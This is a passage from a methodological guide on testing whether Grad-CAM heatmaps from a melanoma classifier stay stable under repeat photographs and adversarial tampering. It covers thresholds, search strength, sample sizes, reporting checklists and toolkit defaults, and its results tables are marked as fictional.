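For this clinic, the prediction should count as unchanged only if the melanoma probability stays on the same side of 20 per cent. Requiring only the same top class would miss a fall from 30 to 10 per cent, which leaves "not melanoma" as the top class but means the patient no longer gets a biopsy. Young and colleagues used a similar rule, with a threshold of 20.9 per cent that matched the sensitivity of dermatologists' decisions. The tampering search also needs a limit on the change in the logit, say 0.5. Without it, the search could lower the probability from 90 to 21 per cent, and the resulting change in the heatmap would count as a success.

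The tester mainly measures the share of the heatmap's total score that lies inside a dermatologist's outline of the lesion. A change of more than 20 percentage points is a failure. This measure can't detect movement within the lesion, so the tester also computes cosine similarity. Heatmaps of unrelated pilot lesions have an average similarity of 0.40. The tester sets the threshold at 0.70, halfway between that average and a perfect match of 1, after checking with the dermatologists that heatmaps below it seem to highlight different evidence. A heatmap that fails on either measure fails the test.

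A demonstration from NRTK, a toolkit for testing models on degraded images, shows why testers have to choose the similarity measure before running the test. *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation* blurs two CIFAR-10 pictures with windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and compares their heatmaps with those of the unblurred pictures. For the picture of a ship, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.36 to 0.05 as the window grows. The scaled squared difference, where 0 means identical, goes from 1.12 to 0.85 to 2.96, so the heatmap seems to recover at the middle setting. A tester who chose the measure afterwards could report either pattern. The accompanying text says that the squared difference confirms a steady decline, but for both pictures it improves between the first two settings.

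### Checking that the search is strong enough

The tester runs the search on the pilot lesions at 4 grey levels and keeps doubling both the steps and the restarts until two doublings in a row each add no more than one failure. The tester also fixes this stopping rule in advance.

| Steps × restarts | Failures among 100 pilot lesions (fictional) |
|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 3 |
| 100 × 2 | 8 |
| 200 × 4 | 12 |
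| 400 × 8 | 13 |
| 800 × 16 | 13 |

The clinic can use 400 steps and 8 restarts for the main test. At larger budgets, one restart should begin from the worst picture found at the next smaller budget, so that the result can't appear to improve as the budget grows.

The count can also level off because every restart gets stuck, so the tester needs a control, an explanation method that other researchers have already broken. The control shouldn't also fail under random noise, because then even a bad search would break it. Gradient × input is therefore unsuitable, since it did as badly under speckle noise as under the search in the skin-photograph tests by Repetto and colleagues. Grad-CAM++ is a better control because it held up much better under the noise. If the clinic's search can't bring the SSIM of Grad-CAM++ on a similar network close to the 0.53 that Repetto and colleagues reported at 2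 grey levels, the search is probably too weak to support a favourable result for Grad-CAM.

### How many lesions to test

The calculation for random noise samples also works across lesions. If none of 300 independent lesions fails, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate p is below about 1 per cent, because (1 − p)³⁰⁰ drops to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of lesions. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6 per cent.

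The limit applies only to the tested condition, which here is simulated repeats with this camera, model and explanation method, for lesions on which the model's decision did not change. In the tampering test, finding no failures in 300 lesions would put an upper limit on the share of lesions for which this search succeeds, but a better search might succeed more often.

The 300 lesions also have to come from different patients, so that the trials are independent. With ten photographs of each of 30 lesions, the limit is closer to 10 per cent if all ten tend to pass or fail together. Similarly, if only 30 of the 300 lesions are melanomas, a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent among them. Stability can differ between diagnoses. Elangovan and Ting compared maps before and after further training, and when they switched from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ on InceptionV3,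 the overlap fell from 0.720 to 0.404 for COVID-19 but only from 0.767 to 0.725 for lung opacity.

The clinic also has to allow for lesions that drop out because the model's decision changes. If that happens to about 30 per cent of them, as in the real repeats of Young and colleagues, the clinic needs to start with about 430 lesions to end up with 300.

### Two conclusions from the same results

The clinic simulates a repeat photograph for each of 430 lesions. For the tampering test, it draws 300 of these lesions at random, without first removing those for which the model's decision changed.

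| Test (fictional results) | Lesions | Failing heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated repeat, same decision | 300 | 0 |
| Simulated repeat, different decision | 130 | 52 |
| Search, 1 grey level | 300 | 0 |
| Search, 2 grey levels | 300 | 3 |
| Search, 4 grey levels | 300 | 38 |
| Search, 8 grey levels | 300 | 171 |
| Search, 16 grey levels | 300 | 268 |

These results justify the following conclusion:

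> In simulated repeat photographs of 430 lesions, the classifier kept its biopsy decision for 300 (70 per cent). The Grad-CAM heatmap met our criteria in all 300, so we are 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases. The decision changed for the other 130 lesions, and the heatmap moved in 52 of them. Someone who alters the file can move the heatmap without changing the decision. We searched for such alterations and found them for 1 per cent of lesions with changes of up to 2 grey levels, and for 57 per cent with changes of up to 8, which dermatologists did not reliably notice. We did not test other cameras or explanation methods.

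This one overclaims:

> The model's explanations are robust. Heatmaps were stable in 100 per cent of repeat photographs and under adversarial attack at 1/255, so dermatologists can rely on them to see why the model suspects melanoma.

The figure of 100 per cent leaves out the 130 lesions for which the decision changed, and readers can't tell from it that the repeats were simulated. Quoting only 1/255 hides the failures the clinic found at 2/255 and above. The phrase "the model's explanations" suggests that the result covers any explanation method. Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should either test several methods or limit the claim to the one they tested. The last part of the sentence is about faithfulness, which neither test measured.

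### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist (R1 to R10) for studies that use attribution maps. They offer it as a proposal that the research community has not ratified. The table compares the checklist with what a reader needs to interpret a stability test.

| What to report | Covered by the checklist? |
|---|---|
| The claim, the users and who could alter the pictures | No |
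| Model, output explained, explanation method and all its settings | Yes, R1 to R7 |
| Kind of change, norm, budget, pixel scale and input size | No |
| Number of samples, or steps and restarts, and evidence that more would not change the result | No. R7 covers the computation of the map, not the test |
| Prediction rule, and retention rate at each budget | No |
| Comparison measure, alignment and failure threshold, with the similarity at zero budget and between unrelated pictures | Partly. R9 asks for a stability metric, R2 for the processing of the map |
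| Number of independent patients, failures and the upper limit | No |
| A faithfulness metric and a check with randomised weights | Yes, R8 and R9 |
| Conditions that the test did not cover | Partly. R10 asks for known failure modes |

R4 mentions a perturbation distribution, but this is the one that methods such as LIME use to produce the map. The reporting card in *Evaluating Explainability* fills part of the first gap because it has a section for the audience, the task and the model.

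The checklist is useful for identifying the explanation but not for judging a stability result. Its worked example for an image classifier reports "max-sensitivity = 0.18 at r=0.02". This radius could mean changes of up to 5.1 grey levels if pixel values are on a 0–1 scale, or up to 1.2 in the red channel after the usual normalisation. A reader also can't tell how many images the tester sampled or whether the predicted class stayed the same. The other worked example, a credit-risk model, reports only a faithfulness metric, although under R9 it should also report a stability metric.

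### Toolkit defaults

R9 recommends Quantus for computing these metrics. A tester who accepts a toolkit's defaults lets its developers choose the budget, and default budgets differ widely between toolkits. The next table gives the defaults for max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map over a set of random samples. The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, a library of explanation methods and metrics, includes a version of this test.

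| Toolkit | Default radius | Default samples | Does the prediction have to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 0.2 | 200 | Only if the tester switches this on |
| Captum | 0.02 | 10 | No |
| attribench | None, the tester must choose | None, the tester must choose | No setting for it |

If pixels are scaled to 0–1, Quantus' default radius equals 51 grey levels, ten times Captum's. Captum adds uniform noise to the input as supplied, normalised or not, and doesn't clip the result, so a black pixel can end up with a value below the valid range. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* uses a radius of 0.1 with 10 samples instead of the toolkit's defaults.

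The number of samples also affects the score, because adding samples can raise the largest change found but never lower it. If all ten samples pass, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of the possible noise patterns would cause a failure. If all 200 pass, that bound falls to 1.5 per cent. None of these defaults supports a claim about tampering, because they all rely on random samples.

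Even "Quantus with default settings" is ambiguous. For the average-sensitivity metric, the Quantus documentation lists uniform noise as the default in the function's signature but Gaussian noise in the description. The noise function also has its own default radius of 0.02, a tenth of the metric's default. For max-sensitivity, heatmap normalisation is off by default in the signature but on in the description. The tester should record the noise function and values that the software actually used.

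Quantus can enforce a prediction rule, since all its robustness metrics have an option that returns a missing value if the prediction changes (*Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*). A tester who uses this option should count the missing values to calculate the retention rate. The principle quoted in Xplique's *Average Stability* documentation likewise applies only to inputs with similar model outputs.

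### What to cut when computation is limited

With 400 steps and 8 restarts, the tampering test takes 3,200 steps for each lesion at each budget. For 300 lesions and five budgets, that is 4.8 million steps, or about 27 hours at 50 steps per second. The repeat-photograph test needs only two heatmaps per lesion and finishes in minutes, so nearly all the time saved has to come from the tampering test's search.

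The clinic can first cut the number of budgets by dropping 1 and 16 grey levels, which leaves 2, 4 and 8. A lesion that fails at one budget needs no further search at the larger ones. With the results above, these two changes reduce the number of searches from 1,500 to 859 and the time to about 15 hours. The clinic can also run a short search on every lesion and the long one only where the short one finds no failure, since a failure counts equally whichever search finds it.

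The next thing to cut is the number of lesions. If the clinic tests 100 instead of 300 and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 3 per cent, and readers can see from the sample size that the test was smaller. Weakening the search is worse, because it misses failures and makes the explanations look more stable. With 50 steps and one start, the clinic would have found 3 failures per 100 pilot lesions instead of 13. If it can't run an adequate search on even 100 lesions, it should drop the tampering claim.

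Any version of the test should keep the run at zero budget, the comparison of unrelated lesions and the count of changed decisions. Together they need only a few hundred extra heatmaps, and nobody can interpret the other scores without them.
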